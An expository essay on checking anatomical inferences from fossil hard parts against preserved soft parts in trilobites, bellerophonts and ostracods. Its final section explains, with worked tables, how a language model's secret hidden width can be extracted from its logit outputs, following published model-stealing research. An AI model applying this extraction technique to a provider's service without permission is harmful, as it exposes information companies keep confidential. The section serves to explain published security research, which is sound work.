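A fossil with its soft parts in place would settle whether the animal had torsion, provided it showed the anus or gills together with the mouth. Occasionally a blood vessel leaves a mark that could provide some of the same evidence. The Ordovician shell *Floripatella*, from Utah, has a horseshoe-shaped muscle scar, and in 1988 Ellis Yochelson identified it as the oldest true limpet. But the same internal mould has a Y-shaped mark that resembles a vessel, next to a hollow that may have held the heart.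 If these were at the back of the animal, it had no torsion, regardless of its muscle scar. Specimens of the coiled Cambrian shell *Pelagiella* from Pennsylvania, about 512 million years old, also preserve traces of the body, in this case impressions of what were probably clusters of bristles. Palaeontologists have described *Pelagiella* as untwisted, partly twisted and fully twisted, and the bristles alone cannot settle the question because they do not show where the anus was.

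Rollins and Batten remarked that there would be room for speculation until someone found a living bellerophont. Such a find is unlikely, since the last known bellerophonts are Triassic. But the fossil record of *Tryblidium* and its relatives stops even earlier, in the Devonian, and living relatives have been found. Even a living bellerophont might not settle the argument, because if the group evolved twice, an animal from one branch would not show whether the other underwent torsion.

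## Trilobite heads and the leg pair that the furrows did not show

Arguments about bellerophont anatomy have lasted so long because nobody has found a bellerophont with its soft parts in place. Trilobite anatomy is easier to check. These marine arthropods existed for almost 300 million years, until about 250 million years ago, and palaeontologists have named some 22,000 species, nearly all from the hard upper shield alone. *Three-dimensionally preserved appendages of the early Cambrian trilobite Yunnanocephalus yunnanensis* (Collantes, Losso and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 of those species have been found with some or all of their limbs. In these species, researchers can compare the number of limbs they would infer from the shield with the number the animal had.

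### How furrows became a way of counting limbs

A trilobite's head shield consists of several fused body segments. A raised lobe, the glabella, runs along the middle, and furrows cross it or cut into its sides in pairs. The rearmost is the occipital furrow. Most trilobites have three more in front of it, which palaeontologists number 1 to 3 from back to front. Some also have a fourth furrow, or a pair of small pits near the front of the glabella.

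The shield projects inwards beneath these furrows to form apodemes, knobs or ridges where muscles attached. The thorax, the flexible middle part of the body, has similar apodemes near the front of each plate, and each plate has one pair of legs. The occipital furrow looks much like a joint between thoracic plates. Bergström (1973), in *Trilobite segmentation*, pointed out that in many early trilobites the furrows further forward closely resemble the occipital furrow in course and depth. This makes the head look like a continuation of the thorax, so it was reasonable to suppose that each furrow marked the muscles of one pair of limbs.

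For several decades the preserved limbs seemed to confirm this. The standard trilobite had four furrows and four pairs of head appendages, one of antennae and three of legs. Preserved guts had up to four pairs of side branches in the head. The region where the eyes develop counts as a further segment without limbs, so the head had five segments in total. Hou (2021), in *Respiratory System and Head Segmentation Revealed From Trilobite Appendages*, notes that researchers based explanations of how arthropod heads evolved on this count.

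Other researchers had counted as many as eight segments. The number of visible furrows varies between species, up to a maximum of six, so a count can depend on which trilobite one chooses. It can also depend on theory, as it did in 1957 when Palmer reached eight using Raw's idea that every third segment is enlarged. He identified two enlarged segments at the front of the head, so he placed two ordinary ones between them. Bergström tested the idea on the thorax, where the enlarged plates are easy to see. The enlarged plate is the third in *Olenellus* and seems to be the second in *Schmidtiellus*, while young paradoxidids have both the first and second enlarged. If the rule fails in the thorax, there is little reason to trust it in the head, where the segments are fused.

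### A fourth pair of legs under the head

The count of three leg pairs was itself a revision. Charles Beecher had described the limbs of *Triarthrus eatoni*, a trilobite from New York State, in the 1890s, and he gave its head four pairs of legs. Bergström still accepted four in 1973. He had three grounds:

- Earlier workers had reported four leg pairs, plus antennae, in *Triarthrus*, in *Olenoides serratus*, from the Burgess Shale of British Columbia, and in *Ceraurus*.
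- In some early trilobites the series of similar lobes and ridges continues far enough forward to make five segments, but no further.
- *Oryctocephalites gelasinus* has five pairs of furrows, which is enough for the antennae and four pairs of legs.

Soon afterwards the count fell to three pairs of legs. Harry Whittington counted three in his detailed 1975 study of *Olenoides*, relying mainly on three specimens in which he thought all the head limbs had survived. John Cisne's work on *Triarthrus* in the 1970s and early 1980s also supported three. On this view, the fourth pair in the older reconstructions belonged to the thorax and had moved forwards.

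Hou examined about 150 specimens of *Triarthrus* and 100 of *Olenoides*, and concluded that the older number was right. The legs are hard to count because they shift as a carcass settles and sediment flattens it. The head legs tended to rotate forwards and pile up, which hid the small first pair under the legs behind it. Earlier counts relied on the tips of the legs, which move most. Hou instead traced the bases, which are larger and more firmly attached to the body.

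In *Triarthrus*, where pyrite has replaced the soft parts, finding the extra pair of legs required X-rays and micro-CT scans. Hou analysed eighty well-preserved specimens and found the pair in the seven best. In one scan, what earlier workers would have taken for the base of a single leg separates into two, with a bright patch where they overlap and a sharp dark line between them.

The evidence from *Olenoides* depends more on reinterpreting old specimens. Whittington had identified one structure as a left antenna. Hou examined the matching half of the fossil under water to see it better, and found that the structure narrows in distinct steps and has about five spines around one of its joints, like *Olenoides* legs, whereas the animal's right antenna tapers gently. This is good evidence that the supposed left antenna is a leg. Another specimen has four pairs of legs with well-preserved tips.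 Whittington had described all four but did not accept them as evidence because most specimens seemed to have three.

Two other specimens are less convincing. In one, the first pair is little more than a trace of the limb base and a few spines, partly because preparing the fossil damaged that area. In the other, Hou marks the two front pairs with question marks and says the first is hard to tell apart from the exoskeleton.

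Jin-Bo Hou and Melanie Hopkins published the case in the journal *Palaeontology* in 2024, using newly recovered specimens of *Triarthrus*. The American Museum of Natural History's *Trilobite Fossils from Upstate New York Reveal “Extra” Set of Legs* explains that the limbs are preserved in three dimensions, so researchers can see them directly from below. Hou and Hopkins count six segments in the head, one for the eyes, one for the antennae and four for the legs. The extra pair is partly inferred from symmetry, since the American Museum of Natural History's *New York State Fossils Reveal Extra Set of Trilobite Legs* describes the discovery as an additional leg that was "no doubt" one of a pair.

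The leg pair is visible in seven of eighty specimens, which leaves some room for doubt, so evidence from other species matters. Some of the best comes from *Convergent evolution of ventral adaptations for enrolment in trilobites and extant euarthropods* (Losso, Affatato and colleagues, 2023), whose main subject was how trilobites rolled into a ball. The study used thin slices of rock that Charles Walcott had cut in the 1870s from trilobites found in a New York quarry. Calcite had filled the spaces left by the soft parts before the fossils could be flattened, so the legs are close to their original positions.

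One lengthwise slice through a partly rolled-up *Flexicalymene senaria* contains a row of 22 wedges, four of them under the head. Losso and colleagues interpret the wedges as the bases of legs. They also considered whether the wedges could be apodemes or other muscle attachments, but those would be part of the mineralised shield. The shield's original calcite is easy to recognise in the slices, and the wedges lack it. A slice through *Ceraurus* in another direction shows a leg base with the rest of the leg attached.

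Collantes and colleagues also found four pairs of legs under the head of a much older trilobite, *Yunnanocephalus*, from the early Cambrian of China. They scanned four specimens, and the two that still had limbs had antennae and all four pairs. A typical trilobite leg has two branches, a lower one for walking and an upper one fringed with fine filaments. The first leg of *Yunnanocephalus* has both branches, but in *Protolenus* and *Gigoutella*, two Cambrian trilobites buried in volcanic ash in Morocco, the first leg's walking branch is tiny or absent and its upper branch is shaped like a whip. In a flattened fossil, a leg like that would be easy to miss or to mistake for an antenna. Two specimens are not many, but with the *Flexicalymene* slice they make it much less likely that the fourth pair in *Triarthrus* is an accident of preservation.

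### How two pairs of legs could share a furrow

If a trilobite's head had a pair of antennae and four pairs of legs, it had five pairs of appendages but usually only four furrows. In Hou's explanation, each limb still had its own attachment site, but not every site had its own furrow.

The argument starts from the hypostome, a hard plate under the head near the mouth. Two wings at its front reach up to the pits near the front of the glabella, so Hou assigns those pits to the hypostome. The antennae come out through notches in the hypostome's sides. If they were attached at furrow 3, they could curve gently down and forwards, but from the pits they would have to bend about 90 degrees. The pits also look too small to hold both the antennae and the hypostome.

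The mouth was near the back of the hypostome, roughly level with the lobe between furrows 1 and 2. The first legs have spines at their bases that reach the back edge of the hypostome and probably helped with feeding, so Hou places their attachment at furrow 2. Hou assigns the last pair of head legs to the occipital furrow because that furrow closely resembles the joints of the thorax. This leaves two pairs of legs but only furrow 1 as an attachment site. In some trilobites this furrow forks towards the middle of the head, and the lobe behind it is usually longer than its neighbours. Hou proposes that the second pair of legs attached at the front branch and the third at the rear branch, and that the two sites had merged where no fork is visible.

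| Mark on the head shield | One appendage pair per furrow | Hou's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pits at the front | No appendage | Hypostome |
| Furrow 3 | Antennae | Antennae |
| Furrow 2 | First legs | First legs |
| Furrow 1 | Second legs | Second and third legs |
| Occipital furrow | Third legs | Fourth legs |
| **Total appendage pairs** | **4** | **5** |

Both columns fit the same four furrows, so we cannot infer the number of limbs from the furrows without also knowing whether attachment sites can merge, as two muscle scars seem to have done in the living mollusc *Vema*.

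Counting marks can also overestimate the number of legs if some of the marks have nothing to do with limbs. *Ectillaenus katzeri* has four pairs of muscle scars on its head, and a 1959 reconstruction matched them to four pairs of legs. The total agrees with Hou's, but the matching looks wrong, so if Hou is right, the number was correct by coincidence. In a specimen with the hypostome still in place, the front scars line up with the hypostome's wings and the second pair with the notches for the antennae. A leg attached at the front scars would have been ahead of the antennae, too far forward to pass food to the mouth.

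The model is less secure than the leg count because Hou observed the limbs but inferred their attachments, mainly from the positions of the mouth and hypostome. Cisne reconstructed the muscles of *Triarthrus* from X-ray photographs of pyrite fossils, but he accepted only three pairs of head legs, so his reconstruction cannot show where a fourth pair was attached. Hou re-examined some of the same photographs. In one specimen, Hou sees the crushed remains of two pairs of head legs in front of the two that Cisne had recognised.

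Bergström's older proposal also has four pairs of legs, but he matched every pair of limbs to its own pair of furrows. He assigned one of the five pairs of furrows in *Oryctocephalites* to the antennae and the other four to the legs. The pits at the front are then a sixth pair. Like Hou, he connected them to the hypostome, but he suspected that the hypostome was partly the remnant of another pair of limbs. In living insects, limb buds in front of the antennae fuse into the labrum, a kind of upper lip, and the hypostome is roughly the hard covering of the trilobite's labrum. Bergström therefore counted six segments in the head, as Hou and Hopkins did, but his six included one for the hypostome and left out the eye region, which he did not regard as a true segment.

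A key difference between the two models is whether the pits and the fourth furrow are the same mark. Hou treats them as equivalent, but Bergström described both in *Oryctocephalites*, one just outside the other. This seems to me a problem for Hou's model, at least in that trilobite. Hou objects that models like Bergström's, with one appendage for each of five furrows, would put the antennae and first legs much too far in front of the mouth. Both models include all the limbs researchers have found, so the limbs alone cannot show which is right, but a fossil with muscles still running from the legs to the shield might.

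### Scars that may belong to the gut

Some trilobites have extra marks on the front lobe of the glabella, called frontal auxiliary impressions. Joachim Barrande described them in the mid-nineteenth century in Devonian trilobites from what is now the Czech Republic. Lerosey-Aubril, Hegna and Olive (2011), in *Inferring internal anatomy from the trilobite exoskeleton*, found them in *Phillipsia belgica*, a Carboniferous species and the youngest trilobite known to have them. They compared the impressions with marks in living animals and suggested that muscles might have run from these spots on the shield to a crop, a pouch in the front of the gut.

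The marks could also have come from muscles for the hypostome or the antennae, which may have attached nearby. Fossil guts were not clear evidence of a crop either. Most of the reported examples that Lerosey-Aubril and colleagues reviewed were simple tubes with pairs of side glands, and only a few showed possible signs of a pouch. They reconciled the two kinds of evidence by proposing that crops evolved late and separately in several groups of trilobites, where stronger muscles around the crop would have left clearer marks. They also suggested how fossilisation could preserve the marks in some specimens and not in others.

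The arrangement of the marks varies considerably even within a species, as *Frontal auxiliary impressions in the Ordovician trilobite Dalmanitina* (2021) shows in twelve well-preserved internal moulds of head shields. The moulds still share a pattern near the front of the glabella, with two pairs of marks around a single central mark and a third pair further back and to the sides. Because of this shared pattern, the marks probably have an anatomical cause, but their variation makes it risky to assign each one to a particular muscle.

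Preserved guts are more direct evidence of whether early trilobites had crops. Hopkins, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The oldest known digestive system*, studied 270 trilobites from the early Cambrian of southern China. In several specimens of *Palaeolenus lantenoisi* and *Redlichia mansuyi*, they found a swollen area under the front of the glabella, stained red or brown by iron oxide or hollowed out by weathering. They interpret it as a crop. One *Palaeolenus* also has paired digestive glands behind the crop, and the glands in the head line up with the furrows.

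Trilobites did have crops, in roughly the right place, but the 2011 account of their evolution was wrong on an important point, because crops were already present in the early Cambrian and an animal could have both a crop and glands. *Redlichia* had a crop even though its glabella narrows towards the front, so a crop doesn't require a large front lobe. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that whether a gut fossilises depends partly on what the animal had eaten and how far it had digested it, so earlier reports of simple guts may have missed some crops. None of this proves that the impressions are from crop muscles. The best evidence for that would be a specimen with the impressions on its shield and a crop directly beneath them.

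A year later, Lerosey-Aubril and Peel (2018), in *Gut evolution in early Cambrian trilobites and the origin of predation*, described the oldest known frontal impressions, in *Mesolenellus hyperboreus* from North Greenland. They moved the origin of the crop back into the Cambrian, but still thought that the first trilobites had lacked one. They also linked the crop to a shift from picking food off the sea floor to hunting animals buried in it. They inferred a muscle from the mark, a crop from the muscle, and a way of feeding from the crop. Trace fossils, the tracks and burrows that animals leave in sediment, provide some separate support for the last step.

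### Whether body plates match body segments

Unlike the head, the thorax has separate plates that are easy to count. But palaeontologists have long disagreed about whether each segment has the same edges as a plate, or begins partway along one plate and ends partway along the next.

In 1942 Leif Størmer argued for this second arrangement. Part of his evidence was a small spine on the rear edge of the head in some early trilobites. It seemed to belong to the segment in front of the occipital furrow, so the next spine back, on the first plate of the thorax, should belong to the last segment of the head. The joint between head and thorax would then cut through a segment, as the main joint of a living horseshoe crab does.

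His other argument was based on muscles. Robert Snodgrass had proposed that the long muscles of an adult arthropod keep the segment pattern of a worm-like ancestor, in which each muscle ran from one end of a segment to the other. If so, the ends of the muscles mark the original segment borders. Arthropod muscles attach to the hard plates rather than the soft joints, so the borders should be inside the plates. In a trilobite, they would lie along a furrow that crosses each plate, about half a plate from the visible joint. Robert Hessler adopted and developed the argument in a 1962 study of the thorax.

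Bergström agreed with Størmer about which segment the head spine belonged to, but thought that the last head segment was simply reduced and had no spine of its own. He also pointed out that most early fossil relatives of horseshoe crabs seem to lack the divided segment, so the arrangement in living species probably evolved later. In *Redlichia*, what may be traces of arteries run alongside the joint between head and thorax on both sides, which is easier to explain if the joint is a real segment border.

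A deeper flaw in the muscle argument was that it depended on a close relationship between arthropods and annelids, as did the segmented ancestor that some zoologists saw in *Neopilina*. Biologists now group arthropods with other animals that moult. Ortega-Hernández and Brena (2012), in *Ancestral Patterning of Tergite Formation in a Centipede*, explain that studies of genes in embryos have also refuted Snodgrass's idea of how segments form. So even if Hessler located every muscle correctly, he could still have been wrong about the segments.

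Ortega-Hernández and Brena chose the gene *engrailed* as a better marker. In every arthropod studied, and in velvet worms and tardigrades, the embryo switches on this gene in a stripe across the rear part of each segment. Ortega-Hernández and Brena wanted to know whether the stripes line up with the edges of the plates. Other researchers had found that the stripes do in some insects and a millipede, but those animals form their trunks in unusual ways. Ortega-Hernández and Brena therefore used *Strigamia maritima*, a centipede whose trunk is probably closer to the ancestral form.

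They collected eggs on the Scottish coast and stained embryos of different ages to show where *engrailed* was active. Each upper plate starts as two halves, one on either side of the body, which grow up over the yolk and join along the back. The *engrailed* stripe follows the rear part of each half-plate and extends almost exactly as far up the side as the plate. At one stage the half-plates cover 20 to 30 per cent of each side near the front and about half near the rear, and the stripes match them in both places. The bare tissue above the plates has no stripe. This is good evidence that the gene's activity coincides with the plate edges in the centipede.

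No fossil preserves the activity of a gene, so applying this to trilobites requires a phylogenetic bracket. Arthropods and their nearest relatives all have the stripes, so trilobites almost certainly had them too. The connection with plate edges is less certain, because the examples come from insects, millipedes and centipedes, which all belong to one large branch of arthropods. Specialists still disagree about whether trilobites are closer to that branch or to spiders and horseshoe crabs. If trilobites are closer to spiders, the examples come from only one side of the bracket.

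With that caution, the result favours Bergström for the upper side of the body, where each plate would correspond to a segment, but the underside may not have matched. In trilobites with preserved legs, the limbs attach below the joints between plates, and the stripes in the centipede continue into the rear of the limb buds. Ortega-Hernández and Brena inferred that the segment pattern on a trilobite's underside was out of step with the one above. The digestive glands support this, since in several fossils they also line up with the joints. If they were right, Størmer was correct that something was out of step, but he and Hessler were looking for a single segment border that ran through the whole body, and trilobites may not have had one.

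The slices of rolled-up trilobites cannot settle this, though they rule out a difference in number. Losso and colleagues found one pair of leg bases for each plate of the thorax, and a separate series of small plates along the underside with flexible bars between them. But there would still be one pair of legs per upper plate if the whole lower series were shifted by half a plate.

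## Ostracod shells tested against preserved limbs

Ostracods are small crustaceans whose shells have two halves, called valves, hinged along the back. Most are between 0.4 and 1.5 millimetres long, though some marine swimmers reach 30. Their shells are so common in some rocks that English builders have used a limestone full of them, but preserved limbs are even rarer among ostracods than among trilobites. Of the tens of thousands of ostracod species known from the same era, only ten have preserved limbs.

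Zoologists and palaeontologists have had to classify ostracods from different evidence. In 1866 G. O. Sars divided the living species into four groups according to their limbs. *Part Q, Arthropoda 3, Crustacea, Ostracoda*, a handbook by Benson, Berdan and colleagues from the early 1960s, reported that his scheme still worked for living species with minor changes. But some shells from the Palaeozoic, roughly 540 to 250 million years ago, did not fit it. In 1953 Henningsmoen proposed a separate division for them, the palaeocopes, and nobody has yet found an undisputed palaeocope with its limbs. The other two major groups, the myodocopes and the podocopes, have living members.

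Many uses of fossil ostracods did not require the missing limbs. Interest in the fossils surged in the 1920s because oil prospectors could identify layers of rock from the shells alone.

### How the closing muscles mark the valves

An ostracod shuts its shell with adductor muscles, which run across the body between the two valves and meet near the middle at a rod of chitin. Closing the shell stretches an elastic ligament along the hinge, and when the muscles relax, the ligament pulls the valves open. A raised boss forms where a muscle attaches to the inside of the valve, and palaeontologists look for this scar in fossils.

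The scar pattern differs between groups. In *Cytherella* the muscle fibres reach the valve in one tight bundle, while in the large group that includes *Cythere* they spread out and form several bosses. Many palaeocopes seem to have a single round scar about 100 micrometres across. Scars are easy to overlook because the shell appears opaque, but wetting it with oil or water can make them visible.

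Some limb muscles also attach to the shell. One set, from the mandibles (the limbs that chew food), attaches just in front of and below the closing muscles. Benson and colleagues complain that most earlier authors counted its scars as part of the closing set, so older counts of closing-muscle scars may be too high.

Even without knowing what each muscle did, palaeontologists can use the scar pattern to tell species apart. In *Darwinula* the closing-muscle scar is a rosette of segments, and Wakefield found a different pattern in every species he studied, living or fossil. Within *Darwinula cicatricosa*, particular segments vary, and some of them have faint lines, or "scar-sutures", where they might subdivide. Two specimens that differ in one of those segments could therefore belong to the same species.

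Muscles can also affect the outside of the shell. Many Palaeozoic ostracods have up to three grooves, called sulci, running down each valve, with swollen lobes between them. The middle groove lies over the closing muscle, and Benson and colleagues thought the strain of closing the shell had probably produced it. They attributed the groove in front of it to the muscles of a front limb.

The lobes are harder to explain. They are hollow, so some may have held the stomach or reproductive organs, but others may just be the shell between two grooves. The number of grooves is a poor guide to ancestry, since the close relatives *Eukloedenella*, *Kloedenella* and *Dizygopleura* have one, two and three grooves respectively. Benson and colleagues warned that classifying ostracods by their lobes alone leads to confusion.

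### Jaw muscles in an extinct group

Olempska (2015), in *Soft body-related features of the carapace*, used scars to infer the anatomy of beyrichioideans, a group of palaeocopes with some 180 genera, most of them Silurian or Devonian. They have a closing-muscle scar made of many small polygons, a long scar made of eight separate marks, and an oval scar at the front. She interpreted the long scar as belonging to the mandible by comparing it with scars in living ostracods. She also found a small depression in some early Carboniferous shells that matches the place where the top of the mandible pivots in living species.

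There is good evidence that beyrichioideans had a working mandible. Every living group of ostracods has mandibles, and the fossils have both the scar and the pivot, so the inference reaches level I in Witmer's scheme. It also depends little on where beyrichioideans belong on the ostracod family tree, because the mandible is very similar in all the living branches.

Olempska also suggested, tentatively, that these ostracods may have been "actively feeding bottom crawlers". This is less secure. Muscles that moved a mandible fit an animal that bit or chewed its food, but mandibles have other uses. In one group of living podocopes they carry a comb of long bristles, and many ostracods use bristles on the mandible for crawling and digging. The scar shows where the muscles pulled but doesn't show what was on the end of the limb. Becker and Adamczak had proposed in 1990 that a different palaeocope,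 *Aurikirkbya*, filtered its food from the water.

Beyrichioidean shells do provide good evidence about the animals' reproduction. Adults of nearly all species come in two forms, one with a bulging pouch on each valve. Palaeontologists take the pouched form to be the female because a cross-section through one shell, published in 1951, shows juveniles inside the pouches.

The pouch became part of the definition of the group, which caused a problem with the species that Siveter and Siveter (2026) discuss in *Ametrobeyrichia schizopyge*. None of their more than 4,100 specimens, from some 25 places in Britain, has a pouch, although the shells otherwise have all the features of a beyrichioidean. They considered whether collectors had missed the females, whether the females had lived in deeper water, and whether the species belonged to another group. They thought it more likely that the species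 had evolved to keep its juvenile shape as an adult and had lost the pouch. They may well be right, but the shells have not been enough to establish it.

### Three shells that resembled the wrong group

The Herefordshire Lagerstätte, a deposit about 430 million years old in the Welsh Borderland, has provided the best tests of what a Palaeozoic ostracod shell can reveal. Its fossils are calcite fillings inside hard nodules within a layer of volcanic debris, and they preserve the shape of limbs and sometimes of gills.

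In *Preserved appendages in a Silurian binodicope* (2024), Siveter, Briggs and colleagues described *Derima paparme* from a single specimen 1.7 millimetres long. They ground it away 20 micrometres at a time, photographed each new surface, and combined the photographs into a three-dimensional computer model. That spacing gives only about 85 slices along the shell's length, so the model shows whole limbs but few of their joints.

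The fossil has seven pairs of limbs. From front to back, these are two pairs of antennae, the mandibles, two pairs of maxillae (which help with feeding in many ostracods) and two more pairs behind them. At the rear are a furca (a structure with two tapering plates) and a copulatory organ. Siveter and colleagues concluded from the copulatory organ that the animal was an adult male. There is no trace of eyes or internal organs.

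The shell of *Derima* has a small bump and a weaker lobe near the hinge, and a broad rounded bend near the edge. These features place it among the binodicopes, a group of about 135 genera from the Ordovician to the Permian. Nobody had seen a binodicope's limbs before *Derima*. Some palaeontologists class binodicopes as palaeocopes, while others give them their own suborder alongside the palaeocopes. Both classifications separate them from the podocopes.

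The limbs suggest that these ostracods are podocopes. The seventh pair is the most useful evidence, because these limbs are well-developed legs. In one of the two main groups of living myodocopes the seventh limb resembles a worm, and in the other it is very small or missing. *Derima* also lacks the large rounded base that myodocopes have on the second antenna, and the large plates that many of them have on the fifth or sixth limb.

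Several of the differences from myodocopes are parts missing in *Derima*, and in such a small fossil they may not have survived. Each limb seems to have only one branch, for example, but Siveter and colleagues allow that a second branch may have been lost or too small to recover. The position of the anus would also help to separate the two groups, but the specimen does not show it. The seventh legs are better evidence because they are present, and they make it hard to call *Derima* a myodocope.

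A third possibility is harder to exclude. Nobody knows what palaeocope limbs looked like, so palaeocopes might also have had seven pairs, the last of them legs. In that case *Derima* could resemble podocopes because both kept the limbs of a shared ancestor. The find would still place binodicopes closer to podocopes than their shells suggested, but perhaps not inside the group.

Two earlier finds from Herefordshire had already given reasons to doubt classifications based on shells. *An exceptionally preserved myodocopid ostracod from the Silurian of Herefordshire, UK* (Siveter, Briggs and colleagues, 2010) describes *Nasunaris flata*, a fossil with preserved limbs, gills, gut and eyes. These place it in the Cylindroleberididae, a family of myodocopes with living members, but its shell looks more like those of other myodocope families. *A Silurian myodocope with preserved soft-parts* (2013)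 describes *Pauline avibella*, a very large ostracod with preserved limbs, gills and a pair of eyes at the sides. Its soft parts place it among the myodocopids, one of the main divisions of the myodocopes, but its shell has features of the halocyprids, the other main division, and of the palaeocopes.

| Species | What the shell resembles | What the soft parts indicate |
|---|---|---|
| *Nasunaris flata* | Other myodocope families, especially Cypridinidae and Sarsiellidae | Cylindroleberididae, a myodocope family |
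| *Pauline avibella* | Halocyprid myodocopes and palaeocopes | Myodocopid myodocopes |
| *Derima paparme* | Binodicopes, usually classed with or beside the palaeocopes | Podocopes |

The disagreement is smallest in *Nasunaris*, where someone classifying by the shell could have got the major group right and only the family wrong. It is most serious in *Derima*, because it involves one of the main divisions of all ostracods.

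### What failed, and what the finds did not test

In all three cases, the shell's outline and surface relief were poor guides to ancestry above the genus level. Different lineages of ostracods seem to have evolved similar shells, much as many lineages of snails evolved cap-shaped shells like the limpet's. None of the finds shows that palaeontologists were wrong to assign these shells to distinct species, and *Derima* has features that distinguish it from every other member of its family.

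The finds also provide no test of inferences from muscle scars, because Siveter and colleagues classified *Derima* by the bumps and bends of its shell and described no scars. Olempska's beyrichioideans belong to a different group, and her main inference was about a muscle rather than ancestry. *Derima* probably lived on or near the sea floor, since it has none of the swimming features of open-water ostracods, but neither this nor its classification shows whether her beyrichioideans crawled.

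*A gigantic marine ostracod*, about a Cretaceous specimen in amber, notes that some Silurian myodocopes with preserved limbs have both a straight hinge and a groove over the closing muscle, a combination otherwise found mainly in palaeocopes. The groove may still be good evidence of where the muscle was, but it can't show which group the animal belonged to.

Even so, a reconstruction based on the wrong relatives may have the wrong organs. *Pauline* has gills, which imply a heart to pump blood through them. Among living ostracods, only myodocopes have a distinct heart. Someone who had only the shell and mistook it for a palaeocope's would have had little reason to reconstruct gills or a heart.

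Once a fossil ostracod's group is known, living relatives can be an excellent guide to its body. Siveter and colleagues found that the body of *Nasunaris*, which lived some 425 million years ago, differed remarkably little from those of living myodocopes. But the shell has changed more than the body, and palaeontologists usually have to rely on the shell to identify the group.

### From one specimen to 135 genera

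Siveter and colleagues concluded from one male that all binodicopes were podocopes. Treated as a statistical sample, one male is very weak evidence, because it can't rule out with much confidence that only a few of the 135 genera were podocopes. If only 7 were, and each genus was equally likely to be the first one found with limbs, the chance of that first find being a podocope would be 7 in 135, or about 5 per cent. With 14 podocope genera, it would be about 10 per cent.

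The conclusion depends on shared ancestry. If all binodicopes descend from one ancestor that belonged to no other group, they are all on the same branch, so placing one of them is enough to place the rest. Sample size then matters much less, provided the specimen is a binodicope and its limbs have been interpreted correctly.

But the evidence that binodicopes form a single branch comes from their shells. *Derima* is classed as a binodicope only because of its shell, yet it is the find that makes shells look unreliable. Shells could be good evidence of close relationships and bad evidence of distant ones, so the argument isn't quite circular. Two genera that share many small details are more likely to be related than two major groups that share a straight hinge. Somebody still needs to find limbs in a second binodicope, preferably one from a different family.

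If binodicopes belong within the palaeocopes, as some classifications place them, then the palaeocopes might be podocopes too. Siveter and colleagues write that this would affect thousands more genera. That seems too many, since *A Silurian myodocope with preserved soft-parts* put the number of palaeocope genera at about 500, although these contain a great many species. If binodicopes are a separate group, *Derima* provides no direct evidence about palaeocopes, including the beyrichioideans that Olempska studied.

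### Calibrating many shells with a few bodies

Palaeontologists can use fossils with soft parts to check classifications based on shells. They classify a species by its shell, classify it again by its limbs, and compare the results. With enough species, they can learn which shell features go with which kinds of limbs, and then rely on those features when studying the far more numerous fossils that have only a shell.

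If a certain type of shell is supposed to occur only in palaeocopes, a single myodocope with that shell refutes the rule, however unusual the animal was. Finding out how often the rule fails takes many more specimens, and these have been found only slowly. In 2018 *A well-preserved respiratory system in a Silurian ostracod* counted eight Palaeozoic species with soft parts, most of them documented from single specimens. By 2024 there were nine besides *Derima*, with about 20 specimens in total.

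These species are also an unusual sample. Six of the ten, including *Derima*, come from Herefordshire, so they mainly represent animals from one place and time. Six of the ten are myodocopes. The only podocopes known with preserved limbs before *Derima* had the simple bean-shaped shells that palaeontologists expect of the group, so a researcher who calibrated on them alone would have concluded that podocopes were easy to recognise. Size may also matter. *Pauline* was very large, and *Derima* was about twice as long as a typical ostracod, yet the 20-micrometre slices still left much of its detail unclear.

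The biggest gap is the lack of an undisputed palaeocope with preserved limbs, and finding more myodocopes would not fill it. Suppose a fossil record has 1,000 species, of which 300 belong to groups with some preserved limbs and 700 to a group with none. If the limbs show that palaeontologists have misplaced 20 per cent of the 300, or 60 species, the total misplaced could be anywhere from 60 to 760, because any number of the other 700 could be misplaced too. The total would be 200 if the same 20 per cent applied to the 700, but the limbs give no evidence that it does.

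A beyrichioidean with its limbs in place would be especially useful because it could show whether palaeocopes had legs like those of podocopes. If the muscles had survived too, it could show whether the row of eight scars belonged to the mandible, as Olempska inferred.

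## Measuring a language model's hidden width from its outputs

Palaeontologists can check what they infer from ostracod shells against only a handful of fossils with limbs. People who study language models have far more to check against, because developers have published the weights of many models. Anyone can infer something about such a model from its outputs and then check it against the weights. Estimates of the hidden width, the number of activations that a model passes to its final layer, have done very well in this kind of test. A wider model usually has more weights, so the width is a rough guide to size, and many companies keep it secret.

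### Why the logits reveal the width

The activations that reach the final layer are a list, *h*, of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden width. The final layer has a table of weights, *W*, with one row for each token and *d* columns. Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, using the weights in that token's row. In matrix notation, the list of logits is *z* = *Wh*.

This list is usually much longer than *h*. The first LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But if *w*₁ to *w*_d are the columns of *W*, the same formula can be written as

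*z* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*_d*w*_d

so every list of logits is a mixture of the same *d* columns. A new prompt changes the proportions of the mixture but not the columns. All the logit lists therefore lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, however many tokens there are.

Here is an invented model with five tokens and *d* = 2. The last three columns give its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Weights in *W* | *h* = (1, 2) | *h* = (4, 1) | *h* = (2, −3) |
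|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 2, −2 | −2 | 6 | 10 |
| E | 3, 2 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the logits could notice that the third list equals the second minus twice the first. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists. The rank is the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a mixture of the others, and here it is 2, the same as *d*.

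The prompts have to be varied enough. If every prompt gave an *h* that was a multiple of (1, 2), all the logit lists would be multiples of one another and the rank would be 1. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the rank is never more than *d*, and equals *d* if the lists *h* and the columns of *W* both fill all *d* dimensions. So the width of a model with this kind of final layer is identifiable if the prompts make the model use its full width. Otherwise the rank is a lower bound on the width, like a count of muscle scars.

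In practice, services that reveal numerical outputs usually give probabilities, which determine each list of logits only up to an unknown added constant. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant and cannot raise the rank above *d*. Rounding is a bigger problem, because tiny errors keep each list from being an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore look at singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along perpendicular directions, from the most variable to the least. These values drop almost to zero after the *d*th.

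### How well the method worked

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on models whose widths were public.

| Model | Published width | Width inferred from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
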